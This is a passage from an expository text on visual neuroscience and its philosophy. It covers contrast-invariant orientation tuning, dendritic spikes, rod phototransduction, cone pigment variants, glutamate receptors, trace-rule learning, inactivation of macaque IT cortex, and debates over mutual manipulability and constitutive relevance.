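R is the firing rate, V is the average rise in voltage, and β and α are constants. The table compares the sharp threshold with a power law in which β is 0.1 and α is 2.

| Bar | Voltage rise, faint and strong | Spikes per second with a sharp threshold | Spikes per second with a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 10 and 20 mV | 10 and 60 | 10 and 40 |
| Slightly tilted | 6 and 12 mV | 0 and 20 | 3.6 and 14.4 |
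| Horizontal | 2 and 4 mV | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 1.6 |

Under the power law, doubling the voltage multiplies every firing rate by 2^α, which is 4 here. The tilted bar evokes 36 per cent of the response to the vertical bar at either contrast, so the tuning keeps its shape. The power law also sharpens the tuning, because a fivefold difference in voltage between the vertical and horizontal bars becomes a 25-fold difference in firing rate.

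This is exact only if contrast scales the voltage equally at every angle, which may not be true of a real cell. Persi, Hansel and colleagues (2011), in *Power-Law Input-Output Transfer Functions*, worked out which patterns of thalamic and cortical input would keep the width constant in a network of power-law neurons. Their results held even better in simulations with more realistic cells.

In *The emergence of contrast-invariant orientation tuning in simple cells*, Finn, Priebe and Ferster (2007) recorded the voltage inside simple cells in cats. They concluded that properties of the excitatory pathway could explain why the tuning width stays constant as contrast changes, without inhibition from neighbouring cells. One such property is that the voltage fluctuates less from trial to trial at high contrast. A high-contrast bar at the wrong angle may therefore raise the average voltage noticeably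 but still cause few spikes.

The study of primate cells suggests that inhibition may still help keep the tuning of the voltage constant, while fluctuations and the power law would be needed to keep the tuning of the spikes constant. Another possible explanation is that synapses from the thalamus weaken when spikes arrive in quick succession, which would limit how much extra input a strong bar can deliver. *A biologically realistic model of contrast invariant orientation tuning* (Banitt, Martin and Segev, 2007) supports this with a detailed simulation of one type of cat neuron, which shows that the explanation could work, but not that it is correct.

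In monkeys, tuning width is not fully independent of contrast. The primate study found that part of the independence comes from adaptation, in which cells adjust to the contrast they have recently encountered. Because adaptation takes time, tuning width may vary more with contrast in the brief views of core object recognition than experiments with long presentations suggest.

### Inside the dendrites

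So far we have treated the neuron as a single sum of its inputs followed by a threshold. A real neuron's synapses are spread over branching dendrites, and their position matters because a branch can produce its own local spike when enough of its synapses are active together. Suppose each active synapse adds 1 millivolt at the cell body, and four active together on the same branch trigger a dendritic spike that adds another 6. Those four synapses then add 10 millivolts in total, whereas four on separate branches add only 4.

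Dendritic spikes in V1 depend on orientation. Goetz, Groen and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic input patterns triggering local dendritic spikes in vivo*, cite recordings from mouse neurons in layers 2 and 3, just above layer 4. Stripes set off rapid bursts of dendritic spikes only at the neuron's preferred angle. Experimenters could not observe all the synapses on a neuron in a living animal, so Goetz and colleagues used a computer model of the cell to explore which patterns of input could cause the bursts.

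Synapses with the same preferred angle may cluster on the same branch. *Local changes in potassium ions regulate input integration in active dendrites* notes earlier evidence that such clustering helps to start dendritic spikes. In its simulations, clustering can also cause potassium ions that leave the branch to build up outside it, which weakens the currents that normally return the branch to rest.

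The clusters are hard to find, however. Measurements in mice show that synapses with different preferences are mixed together, even on a single branch. According to *Modeling apical and basal tree contribution to orientation selectivity*, few studies have attempted such measurements because recording the tuning of individual synapses is difficult. It remains unclear how a neuron with such mixed inputs fires for only a narrow range of angles.

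The neuron's basal and apical dendrites also receive different signals. The basal dendrites, near the cell body, get most of their input from layer 4 and from nearby cells. The apical dendrites, which reach up to the surface of the cortex, get feedback from other cortical areas. This difference led to the proposal that basal inputs set the neuron's preferred angle and that spikes in the apical dendrites narrow its tuning.

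*Contribution of apical and basal dendrites to orientation encoding in mouse V1* reports a direct test in which researchers used a laser to cut dendrites off individual neurons. Removing the apical dendrites did not change the neurons' orientation tuning. They had to remove two basal dendrites to shift the preferred angle even slightly. Neurons may compensate for such losses, but the result counts against the idea that sharp tuning requires the apical dendrites. In *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception*, Manita, Miyakawa and colleagues (2017) described the role of dendritic spikes in brain function as still unknown, perhaps because most experiments used tissue outside the living brain.

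### Back a stage or down a level?

Some of these explanations cite earlier stages of processing, and others cite the cell's own parts. Hubel and Wiesel explain a simple cell's preferred angle by a row of thalamic inputs, which are causes from an earlier stage and not parts of the cell. The synapses, dendrites and membrane that combine those inputs are parts of the cell, so they belong one or more levels below it. Simple and complex cells, however, are both parts of V1, and the connections between them are part of how V1 comes to respond to an edge in different positions.

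Earlier work had described what simple cells prefer, and testing their connections explained why. The tests also showed that different arrangements of inputs can produce the same preference. In cats, the receptive fields of a simple cell's inputs form a short row, while in mice they are slightly offset from each other.

Findings about the membrane changed what researchers needed to assume about the network. With a sharp threshold, a constant tuning width seemed to require inhibitory connections between cells with different preferred angles. Once researchers took voltage fluctuations into account, they could explain much of the constancy without those connections.

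Research on dendrites has changed the account less so far. If branches produce their own spikes, predicting a neuron's response requires knowing where each synapse sits, as well as the neuron's inputs and their strengths. But neurons kept their tuning after losing whole branches, which suggests that adding up all the inputs and applying one threshold may still be a good approximation for predicting a cell's preferred angle.

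## What do synapses and molecules explain about seeing?

The explanation of how a V1 cell responds to an edge assumed that the eye had already turned light into electrical signals and that each synapse already had a certain strength. Both depend on molecules. Biochemists understand the conversion of light into electrical signals very well, especially in rods, the retinal cells that people rely on in dim light. Cones, which work in brighter light and make colour vision possible, use a similar series of reactions.

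### From a photon to a current

In darkness, a molecule called cyclic GMP holds open some of the channels in a rod's outer membrane, letting in a steady current of positive ions. According to *Monogenic Retinal Diseases Associated With Genes Encoding Phototransduction Proteins*, this current keeps the rod releasing glutamate onto the next cells in the retina. Light reduces the current, so a rod signals light by releasing less glutamate.

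*A quantitative account of mammalian rod phototransduction with PDE6 dimeric activation* (Lamb and Kraft, 2020) models the steps in between and gives the following figures for a single photon:

1. The photon strikes rhodopsin, a pigment in the stack of membrane discs inside the rod. It changes the shape of a small molecule attached to the protein, which makes the rhodopsin active.
2. The active rhodopsin activates copies of a second protein, transducin, at a rate of about 1,250 a second. It stays active for just under 70 milliseconds on average, long enough to activate about 84 of them.
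3. Transducin activates an enzyme, phosphodiesterase. This step brings no gain, because each enzyme molecule needs two transducins to become fully active. At the peak of the response about 24 enzyme molecules are fully active.
4. The enzyme breaks down cyclic GMP. *Sensory Transduction in Photoreceptors and Olfactory Sensory Neurons* puts the gain here at thousands of cyclic GMP molecules for each enzyme molecule.
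5. Channels close as cyclic GMP becomes scarcer. In the model the current varies roughly with the cube of the cyclic GMP concentration, so a fall of 1.3 per cent throughout the rod's outer segment would reduce the current by about 3.8 per cent.

In the model, one photon reduces the dark current by an average of 3.8 per cent, or 0.7 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) out of 18.4. Other estimates are somewhat higher, and *Pepperberg plot* reports that one photon closes 5 to 10 per cent of the open channels. Two more proteins then shut off the rhodopsin, and another enzyme replaces the lost cyclic GMP.

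Researchers agree on the order of these steps but not on the gain at each one. *Sensory Transduction in Photoreceptors and Olfactory Sensory Neurons* reports that one rhodopsin activates only about 20 transducins. The size of the single-photon response can't determine the gain at each step. When Lamb and Kraft used a higher rate of transducin activation than in their earlier model, they compensated by making each enzyme molecule less effective, and the predicted current stayed about the same.

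A further test used bright flashes, which close all the channels. The brighter the flash, the longer they stay closed. In mouse rods, this time starts to lengthen more steeply once a flash activates 4,000 to 5,000 rhodopsins per rod. With the older rate of 300 to 350 transducins a second, the change should come at 12,000 to 20,000 rhodopsins. Lamb and Kraft chose 1,250 a second partly because it puts the change where it was measured, so the match is not an independent prediction. But measurements of how rods scatter light suggest a similar rate.

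### From a current to a sensation

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne measured the faintest flash that people can see. Their observers sat in the dark until their eyes had fully adapted, then reported whether they saw very brief flashes aimed at a part of the retina rich in rods. They saw a flash 60 per cent of the time when 54 to 148 photons reached the eye. After allowing for light lost on the way, Hecht and his colleagues estimated that the rods absorbed only 5 to 14 of these photons.

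The flash covered about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among them, the chance that any two hit the same rod is about 4 per cent. A rod must therefore respond to a single photon. Hecht and his colleagues inferred this from what people reported seeing, decades before anyone could measure the response. In 1979 Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau recorded it in single toad rods.

One photon is enough to activate a rod, but people usually need several to see a flash, partly because heat occasionally activates rhodopsin in complete darkness. Baylor and other colleagues later found that this happens about once every 160 seconds in a monkey's rod, which would give around three false signals a second in a patch of 500 rods. If every such signal caused a sensation, people would see flashes all the time in the dark. The circuits that receive the rods' signals therefore have to discard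 most weak ones, so some real photons go unseen. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues found that people can still detect some single photons. They sent single photons into participants' eyes and had them choose which of two intervals contained the photon. Participants were right 51.6 per cent of the time overall, barely above chance, but 60 per cent of the time when they were most confident.

The molecular account also explains some visual disorders. People who lack either of the proteins that shut rhodopsin off can have Oguchi disease, a form of night blindness, as *Enhanced Mutant Compensates for Defects in Rhodopsin Phosphorylation* describes. But the threshold for seeing a flash also depends on how many rods' signals the retina's circuits add together, which rhodopsin does not determine.

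### One amino acid and a colour match

People with normal colour vision have three kinds of cone, each with a pigment that absorbs some wavelengths better than others. The pigment in the "red" cones comes in two common versions, which differ in the amino acid at position 180 of the protein chain. Some people have serine there and others alanine. The serine version absorbs best at a wavelength four or five nanometres longer than the alanine version does.

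This small difference affects what people see. In a Rayleigh match, a person adjusts a mixture of red and green light until it looks the same as a yellow light. In 1992 Joris Winderickx and colleagues tested 50 men with normal colour vision and found that those with serine typically needed less red in the mixture. A man whose red cones absorb red light better needs less of it to produce the same effect. Men are convenient for this research because the gene is on the X chromosome, and they have only one.

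Adding a whole pigment has a larger effect. Male squirrel monkeys have only two kinds of cone pigment and confuse certain colours with grey. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay Neitz, Maureen Neitz and colleagues reported using a virus to carry the gene for the human red pigment into the retinas of two adult males. About 20 weeks after treatment, the monkeys began to distinguish colours they had always confused, and they still could more than two years later.

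Because the experimenters changed only the pigment, the adult monkeys' circuits must either have been able to use the new signals already or have adjusted to them without any special wiring from infancy. The monkeys could make a new discrimination, but the tests can't show what the colours looked like to them.

### Different pigments, the same ability?

Doctors commonly test colour vision by asking people to read numerals made of coloured dots on the Ishihara plates. Men with either version of the red pigment can pass. Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, concludes that normal colour vision is multiply realised, meaning that different properties of the parts can give a person the same ability. Here, the two pigments differ in the wavelengths they absorb.

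Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that this makes multiple realisation too easy to find, because any difference in the parts would count, even a single molecule. Aizawa replies that a difference counts only if it involves a property that contributes to the ability. Carl Gillett, who developed the theory with Aizawa, compares two aluminium corkscrews, one of which has a yellow tinge from a trace element. The tinge does not help remove corks, so the tinged corkscrew is not a new realisation. Likewise, serine and alanine differ in both their electrical polarity and their effect on absorption, but Aizawa counts only the difference in absorption as relevant to colour vision.

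*Empirical Evidence for Intraspecific Multiple Realization?*, by Strappini and colleagues, argues that if people with different pigments see colours even slightly differently, they have two similar abilities rather than one ability realised in two ways. Rayleigh matches reveal such a difference. Aizawa answers that "normal colour vision" is the ability that the Ishihara test detects, which people can share despite finer differences.

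Aizawa's other answer uses the example of transducin, which acts only after a cone's pigment has absorbed a photon and so does not affect which wavelengths the cone absorbs. Two people's transducins could therefore bind slightly differently while their colour discrimination remained exactly the same. This example is better because it does not depend on how finely anyone tests colour vision, but the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers have measured the absorption of both red pigments, whereas Aizawa infers from known mutations that transducins with different properties are likely to exist among people with normal colour vision.

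The importance of the pigment's molecular detail therefore depends on what is being explained. The difference between serine and alanine explains why two people disagree about a yellow match, but it hardly matters for explaining why most people can read the Ishihara plates.

### Two receptors for one transmitter

In the cortex, most excitatory synapses release glutamate, which acts on more than one kind of receptor. AMPA receptors open as soon as glutamate binds and close again within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors need glutamate too, but a magnesium ion blocks their channel until something else has raised the cell's voltage. Once open, they take about 100 milliseconds to close. These properties suggest that AMPA receptors would be good at passing a new signal forward, and NMDA receptors at strengthening activity that has already begun.

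Self, Roelfsema and colleagues (2012), in *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*, tested this in monkeys. They relied on the fact that a V1 neuron fires more when its receptive field lies on a figure than on the background, even if the pattern inside the receptive field is identical. This extra firing depends on feedback from higher areas, because the receptive field is too small to reveal whether it lies on the figure or the background.

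| Drug | What it blocks | Effect on the response driven by the image | Effect on the extra firing for figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNQX | AMPA receptors | strong reduction | none |
| APV | NMDA receptors | slight reduction | reduction |
| Ifenprodil | NMDA receptors containing the NR2B subunit | increase | reduction |

Ifenprodil weakened the figure signal while the cells' response to the image grew. This result is especially useful because a drug that only made cells less responsive might weaken both.

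The receptors' roles are not completely separate, however. In *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*, both APV and CNQX lowered the firing of V1 neurons, CNQX only slightly more, so NMDA receptors evidently also contribute to ordinary responses. A similar prediction about acetylcholine, another transmitter, failed. In *Effects of muscarinic and nicotinic receptors on contextual modulation*, Herrero and Thiele (2021) expected that blocking one type of acetylcholine receptor in V1 would strengthen the interactions between neighbouring cells, while blocking the other would weaken the input from the thalamus. Instead, the two blockers had much the same effect.

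Drugs that block NMDA receptors can also change what an animal sees. A textured patch seems to have less contrast when a high-contrast texture surrounds it, an effect called the Chubb illusion. In *N-methyl d-aspartate receptor hypofunction reduces visual contextual integration*, a low dose of the NMDA blocker ketamine weakened this illusion in monkeys, so they judged the contrast more accurately. If ketamine had only made them drowsy or inattentive, their judgements should have become worse.

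The results in people conflict. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, cite one experiment in which ketamine made people worse at combining features of a texture and another in which it distorted the representation of objects in early visual areas. They expected similar effects from memantine, an NMDA blocker with milder side effects. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while participants looked at three notched discs that can create the illusion of a triangle, which depends on feedback. Memantine instead made a classifier better at detecting from the recordings whether the illusion was present. A second experiment with new participants gave the same result, but the drug did not change how well people detected the triangle in either experiment.

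Noorman and colleagues suggest several reasons. Memantine and ketamine affect different groups of NMDA receptors, and each also acts on receptors for other transmitters. Memantine may also have made brain activity less variable, which would help a classifier without helping the person. A swallowed drug reaches the whole brain, whereas Self and colleagues applied theirs within V1 in monkeys, so their experiment is the better guide to what NMDA receptors do there.

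None of these experiments measured core object recognition. They are still relevant, because recognizing the images that IT resolves late depends on feedback from the prefrontal cortex. If that feedback acts through NMDA receptors, blocking those receptors in IT should impair recognition of these images more than of easy ones.

### How a synapse could learn that two views show one object

DiCarlo and Cox's suggestion that the brain learns from timing could explain how IT neurons come to tolerate changes in an object's position and size. Nuo Li and James DiCarlo tested it in 2008. A monkey saw an object to one side and moved its eyes towards it. When the object appeared at one chosen position, the experimenters swapped it for a different one during the eye movement, when vision is poor, so that successive images showed different objects.

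After an hour or two, IT neurons distinguished the two objects less well at the position where the swaps had occurred, but not at another position equally far from the centre of gaze. Neurons that had responded more strongly to the first object at the swap position showed a smaller difference, and some began to respond more strongly to the second. Li and DiCarlo found similar changes in tolerance to size in 2010, and reported in 2012 that the learning did not depend on reward. Experience can therefore change tolerance in adult IT cortex without anyone teaching the animal which images belong together.

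These experiments recorded the firing of neurons, not changes at their synapses. One proposal for what the synapses do is the trace rule, which Peter Földiák suggested for tolerance to position and Edmund Rolls extended to other changes in the image. Under ordinary associative learning, a synapse strengthens when its input and the receiving neuron are active together. The trace rule replaces the neuron's present activity with a fading record of its recent activity:

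Δw = α × ȳ(t) × x

ȳ(t) = (1 − η) × y(t) + η × ȳ(t − 1)

Δw is the change in synaptic strength, x is the activity of the input, y(t) is the neuron's current firing and ȳ(t) is the trace. The learning rate α sets how fast the synapse changes, and η sets how much of the old trace carries over to the next time step.

Suppose a neuron responds to a cup on the left but not to the same cup on the right, and the cup moves from left to right. Let α be 0.1, η be 0.8, and the trace start at zero.

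| Cup's position | Neuron's firing | Trace | Change in the synapse for "cup on left" | Change in the synapse for "cup on right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.2 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | +0.016 |

The synapse for "cup on right" strengthens although the neuron is silent when the cup is there, because the trace has not yet faded. With η at 0 there would be no trace, and that synapse would not change. After enough repetitions the neuron will respond to the cup in both positions. If an experimenter replaces the cup with a dog as it moves, the same calculation strengthens the synapse for "dog on right", and the neuron comes to respond to both the cup and the dog. Li and DiCarlo produced this kind of mistake.

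As it stands, the rule can only strengthen synapses. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, dealt with this in VisNet3, a simulated network whose four layers correspond to V2, V4 and the back and front parts of IT. Earlier versions of the network rescaled all of a neuron's synapses after each change, which is hard to imagine a real cell doing. The new version lets each synapse weaken by itself:

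Δw = α × y × (x − w)

Here w is the synapse's current strength, and in most layers the trace replaces y. If the neuron is firing at 1 and an input is silent, a synapse of strength 0.5 loses 0.05, while one of strength 0.1 loses 0.01. Strong synapses from inputs that are silent when the neuron fires therefore weaken fastest.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small version on nine objects, each from nine views. They scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the last layer responds alike to all views of an object and differently to other objects. The new rule averaged 0.92, compared with 0.44 for the old rescaling. A larger network, with 65,536 neurons in each layer, scored 0.85 on 100 objects but only 0.50 on 800. They tested each network only on the views it was trained on, so the scores measure how well it groups familiar views, not whether it would recognise an object from a new angle.

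The model contains no receptors, so its connection to real molecules is loose. Zhang and colleagues propose that the trace could come from the slow closing of NMDA receptors, or from neurons that keep firing for a few hundred milliseconds after an image disappears. If the current through NMDA receptors decays with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, less than 5 per cent of it remains after 300. Rolls originally proposed a trace lasting one to three seconds, which would need something slower. The larger network also did better when neurons with low firing rates took no part in learning, and Zhang and colleagues compare this to the voltage that NMDA receptors need before they open. They add that experimenters still need to test whether synapses in the cortex weaken as the new rule requires.

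### Which molecules matter for recognition?

Many molecules are necessary for recognising a cup but, like the blood vessels in IT, don't explain how anyone tells it from a dog. Neurons can't fire without sodium channels, for example. A molecule makes a more specific difference when changing it alters one aspect of seeing and leaves others much as they were. The red cone pigment makes this kind of difference to colour matches, and the proteins that shut off rhodopsin make it to night vision.

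A molecule can help explain one visual phenomenon but not another. In most tests of core object recognition, the images are bright and the objects differ in shape, so a small shift in the visual pigment's absorption should hardly affect performance. The shift could matter if the objects differed only in colour, like a ripe and an unripe fruit of the same shape.

AMPA receptors may be more than a background condition, even though blocking them in V1 weakens the response to any image. The strength of a synapse depends largely on how many AMPA receptors it has, and learning can change that number. The way the receptors are distributed among a neuron's synapses may therefore explain a good deal of why it prefers cups, although their mere presence does not. Zhang and colleagues represent this distribution as a set of numbers, with no mention of receptors, and their network still learns to group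 views. Synaptic strengths may be enough to predict which objects a neuron prefers, but predicting how a drug would change those strengths also requires knowing about the receptors.

Bechtel thinks that explanations of how the brain processes information should generally go down to chemistry. In *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing* (2022), he argues against treating neurons as electrical switches that differ only in their connections. Some transmitters spread widely instead of acting at one synapse, and can change a cell's metabolism or which of its genes are active. Others, such as dopamine and serotonin, alter how a circuit works without altering its wiring.

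He grants that the switch is a reasonable first approximation when glutamate acts on receptors that are themselves channels. The fast signals from V1 to IT are largely of this kind. Most of his examples of the other chemistry come from outside this pathway, including the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and hormones. A change in gene activity is too slow to affect recognition within 200 milliseconds of an image appearing, though it could alter the state of the visual areas beforehand.

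## How is a finding at one level shown to bear on another?

In the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, which can distinguish a working part of inferior temporal cortex (IT), such as a face-selective neuron, from something that only supports it, such as a blood vessel. Researchers must change the part and measure the effect on the whole, and also do the reverse.

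Let X be a part, such as a cluster of IT neurons, and let S be the whole, such as a monkey recognising a face. X's activity is constitutively relevant to S's activity if:

1. X is part of S;
2. in the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to X's activity changes S's activity; and
3. in those conditions, some change to S's activity changes X's activity.

The changes must be what the philosopher James Woodward calls ideal interventions. Roughly, an ideal intervention on one thing affects a second thing only through the first. A drug that silenced IT but also made the monkey sleepy would not qualify, because sleepiness could also cause wrong answers.

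Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, stress that passing the test is sufficient to establish relevance but does not define it. A part may belong to the mechanism and still fail the test, perhaps because another part compensated for it during the experiment.

In a top-down experiment, a researcher has a monkey discriminate between faces while recording from its cells. Often, though, the monkey only looks at pictures during the recording, so the researcher changes what it sees but not what it is trying to do. In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher silences or stimulates a small site and measures the effect on the monkey's choices. Studies of lesions and electrical stimulation in patients are also bottom-up, but work in monkeys can be much more precise.

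### Silencing and stimulating IT

In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) trained two macaques to report whether a computer-generated face looked male or female. Each face appeared for 100 milliseconds to the left or right of the centre of gaze, and the monkey answered with an eye movement. The researchers made the faces ambiguous enough to keep accuracy between 85 and 95 per cent.

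The researchers first recorded from 353 sites in IT to find where cells responded more to faces than to other objects. They then injected a virus that made nearby neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, which suppresses a cell's firing while light falls on it. On a random half of the trials, an optical fibre lit the tissue for 200 milliseconds. The light removed a median of 33 per cent of the spikes that images evoked. In separate sessions, they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours.

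| Method | Sites | Width of silenced tissue | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 17 face-selective | about 1 mm | 2.0 percentage points lower for faces on the opposite side |
| Light | 23 others in IT | about 1 mm | none detectable |
| Muscimol | 6 face-selective | about 3 mm | 5.5 points lower on the opposite side than on the same side |
| Muscimol | 6 others in IT | about 3 mm | none detectable |

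The opposite side matters because IT neurons respond more strongly to images there. Light had no effect before the virus injection, so heating the tissue cannot explain the result. The light suppressed firing by similar amounts at the other sites, so weaker suppression cannot explain why it had no effect there.

The experiment did not settle what the silenced cells contribute. They might act as a gate that detects a face and lets other areas analyse it, or they might themselves carry the information that separates male from female faces. Afraz and colleagues favour the second explanation because suppressing a region impaired performance more when a linear readout of its responses was better at telling male from female faces. But the same regions also tended to be best at detecting faces, so the cells could still be acting as a gate.

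They also did not test whether silencing these regions would impair recognition of other objects. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports such a test, which used muscimol to silence a face patch in IT. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not significantly worse at detecting bodies or shoes, and they recovered once the drug wore off.

But face patches may be unusual, so Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019), in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, chose 25 sites without looking for any particular preference. They injected enough muscimol to silence a region about 2.5 millimetres across. Two monkeys saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects, such as a dog and a bear. Each monkey did six to ten such discriminations, mixed from trial to trial, using five objects seen from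 varied viewpoints.

Silencing a site lowered d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, by 0.2 on average, but the loss varied widely between discriminations. It was 0.44 for the discrimination that each site's silencing harmed most and 0.06, indistinguishable from no change, for the one it harmed least. The researchers picked these discriminations using half the trials and measured the losses in the other half, so the difference is not just the result of selecting extreme scores. They estimated that one site contributes to about a quarter of such discriminations. Silencing sites less than a millimetre apart produced nearly the same pattern of losses.

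At 11 sites, Rajalingham and DiCarlo had also recorded from nearby neurons. How well these neurons distinguished two objects predicted the loss, but how strongly they responded to the objects did not. This somewhat supports the idea that recognition relies on the information a linear readout extracts from IT, though there were too few recordings to test a readout of the whole population.

Stimulation offers a different test, because adding activity should push choices in a predictable direction. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used a deep neural network to choose where to apply current in IT. The network's units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, where neighbours tend to respond alike. The researchers matched positions on this sheet to electrodes in two monkeys by comparing responses to 4,000 images. For each site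 they generated a series of seven images, each expected to excite the site more than the last, and the monkey judged which end of the series an image resembled. They compared the monkey's choices with and without current.

In the first experiment, the predicted shifts in choice correlated with the observed ones in both monkeys (r = 0.58 and 0.53), but the average shift was not reliably above zero. The second experiment used only one monkey because the signals from the other's electrodes had deteriorated. The average shift was in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the predictions no longer correlated with the shifts at individual sites (r = 0.09). Mehrer and colleagues also did not test randomly chosen sites and images for comparison. Their results are therefore modest evidence that currents in IT can bias a monkey's choices, and weaker evidence that the model can be used to choose the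 best places to apply them.

### How much does a small effect show?

A drop of two percentage points may seem too small to matter, but a small effect is what one would expect if many sites share the work. Suppose a monkey's choice depends on the sum of signals from 100 equally informative clusters, each with its own random fluctuations. In that case d′ is proportional to the square root of the number of clusters still working. If d′ is 2 with all of them intact, silencing some has these effects on a two-way choice:

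| Clusters silenced | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 83% |
| 50 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 90 | 0.63 | 62% |

Silencing ten clusters lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though the choice depends entirely on clusters of this kind. The numbers would differ in real cortex, where neighbouring neurons share some of their fluctuations.

A small but reliable drop is therefore good evidence that a site contributes to the task, but it doesn't measure how much recognition depends on IT as a whole or show that the monkey needs that particular site. Finding no drop is weaker evidence, since the site's contribution may be too small to detect or the task may not require it.

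Even very large lesions of IT have often had modest effects. Rajalingham and DiCarlo cite a study in which removing the front of IT on both sides lowered monkeys' accuracy by only 10 to 15 percentage points, whereas a complete loss would have lowered it by 40. Other areas may have taken over some of the work as the animals recovered. The tests may also have been too easy, letting the monkeys succeed without recognising objects across different views.

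Compensation can also happen quickly. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018) reports that using light to silence cells in MT, the motion area, changed monkeys' choices, but that the effect weakened over tens of minutes. The researchers suggest that later areas adjusted how they used MT's signals. They also found signs of compensation in under a second. An effect measured late in a session may therefore understate what the silenced cells normally do. Turning the light on for only some trials, as Afraz and colleagues did, makes small effects easier to detect but doesn't prevent this adjustment.

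A manipulation that spreads beyond its target can cause the opposite error, making the target seem more important than it is. In *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons*, injecting the drug muscimol into IT made a monkey worse at judging gloss. The effect was larger after 18 hours than after 30 minutes, probably because the drug had silenced a wider area by then. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* estimates that about 82 per cent of the injected volume stayed within the targeted face patches. Even a drug that stays in place can alter distant areas by depriving them of their usual input.

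Silencing a face patch also alters how monkeys move their eyes over faces, according to *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*. When viewing times are long, monkeys might therefore recognise faces poorly because they look in the wrong places. Showing the image for only 100 milliseconds largely avoids this problem, because it disappears before the eyes can explore it.

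### Can anyone change the whole without changing its parts?

Mutual manipulability also has a problem that better experiments could not remove. A monkey's recognition of a face consists of what its working parts do, so nobody can change the recognition without also changing at least one part. Philosophers call an intervention like this, which changes several things at once, "fat-handed".

This conflicts with Woodward's requirement. An ideal intervention to test whether recognition affects a cluster in IT would have to change the cluster only by changing recognition. Showing the monkey a face does not do this, because the image sets off activity in the retina, then V1 and eventually the cluster, and all of this activity is part of recognising the face.

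Romero, in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), describes the difficulty as an inconsistency between three claims: Woodward-style interventions reveal causes, similar interventions reveal constitutive relevance, and there is no causation between levels. If the second claim is right, an experiment that establishes a part's relevance would also seem to establish that the part and the whole cause each other, which the third denies. Romero argues that the conflict is only apparent because the interventions are fat-handed, meaning that they change the part and the whole directly, not one through the other.

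In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own parts is impossible. Their objection applies only to the top-down half of the test, since they accepted that ideal interventions on parts, such as silencing a cluster, may well be possible.

One response, which Woodward proposed in 2015, is to relax the requirement so that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) reports the worry that this would credit wholes with causal powers that only their parts have.

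Baumgartner, Lorenzo Casini and Beate Krickel proposed instead to use fat-handedness as evidence. An intervention that changes a part and the whole simultaneously, and directly changes at most one thing at each lower level, would indicate that the part helps to make up the whole. Kistler objects that biological mechanisms rarely allow such a selective intervention, because many of their parts work in parallel. Light in IT, for instance, suppresses many neurons at once, and each has many channels.

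### Between the image and the choice

Craver and colleagues respond by describing the experiments differently. They represent the whole process by its input and its output, which for face recognition could be the image and the monkey's choice. An experimenter can change the input without having to intervene on the whole process. They offer four conditions that are jointly sufficient to establish a part's relevance. Applied to a cluster in IT, these are:

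- **Top-down.** When the image starts the process and the choice follows, the experimenter also detects activity in the cluster.
- **Inhibition.** When the image starts the process but the experimenter suppresses the cluster, the choice changes or does not occur.
- **Stimulation.** When the experimenter stimulates the cluster, the choice occurs.
- **Matching.** The activity that the experimenter suppresses or stimulates is of the same kind as the activity detected in the top-down experiment, and the amounts overlap.

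The matching condition helps to rule out the blood vessel as part of the recognition mechanism, even though blood flow seems to pass the original test of mutual manipulability. Blocking the vessel would impair recognition, and recognising things increases blood flow in active areas, which many brain-imaging methods measure. But a blockage stops the flow, while recognition raises it slightly, so the resulting levels of flow do not overlap. The increase also takes seconds to develop, and the monkey has already chosen by then.

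The experiments in IT meet the conditions for inhibition better than they meet the conditions for stimulation. Current shifted the monkeys' choices between two options while they viewed an image, which is a weaker effect than producing the choice by itself. It is also doubtful that the stimulation matches the activity an image causes, because current excites cells around the electrode regardless of their preferences, while an image excites them selectively.

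According to Craver and colleagues, such experiments are good evidence because constitutive relevance is "causal betweenness", meaning that a part belongs to the mechanism if its activity lies on a causal path from the input to the output. The image causes the cluster to fire, and the firing contributes to the choice, so the cluster is part of the mechanism. This account doesn't require a causal relation between the cluster and the whole process. Harinen (2014) had already developed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

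In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that the new account preserves the aim of mutual manipulability, which was to explain constitution as a non-causal relation. The account does partly give up that aim, since it explains the relation of part to whole by causes within the process. This may matter little to an experimenter deciding whether a cluster belongs to the mechanism.

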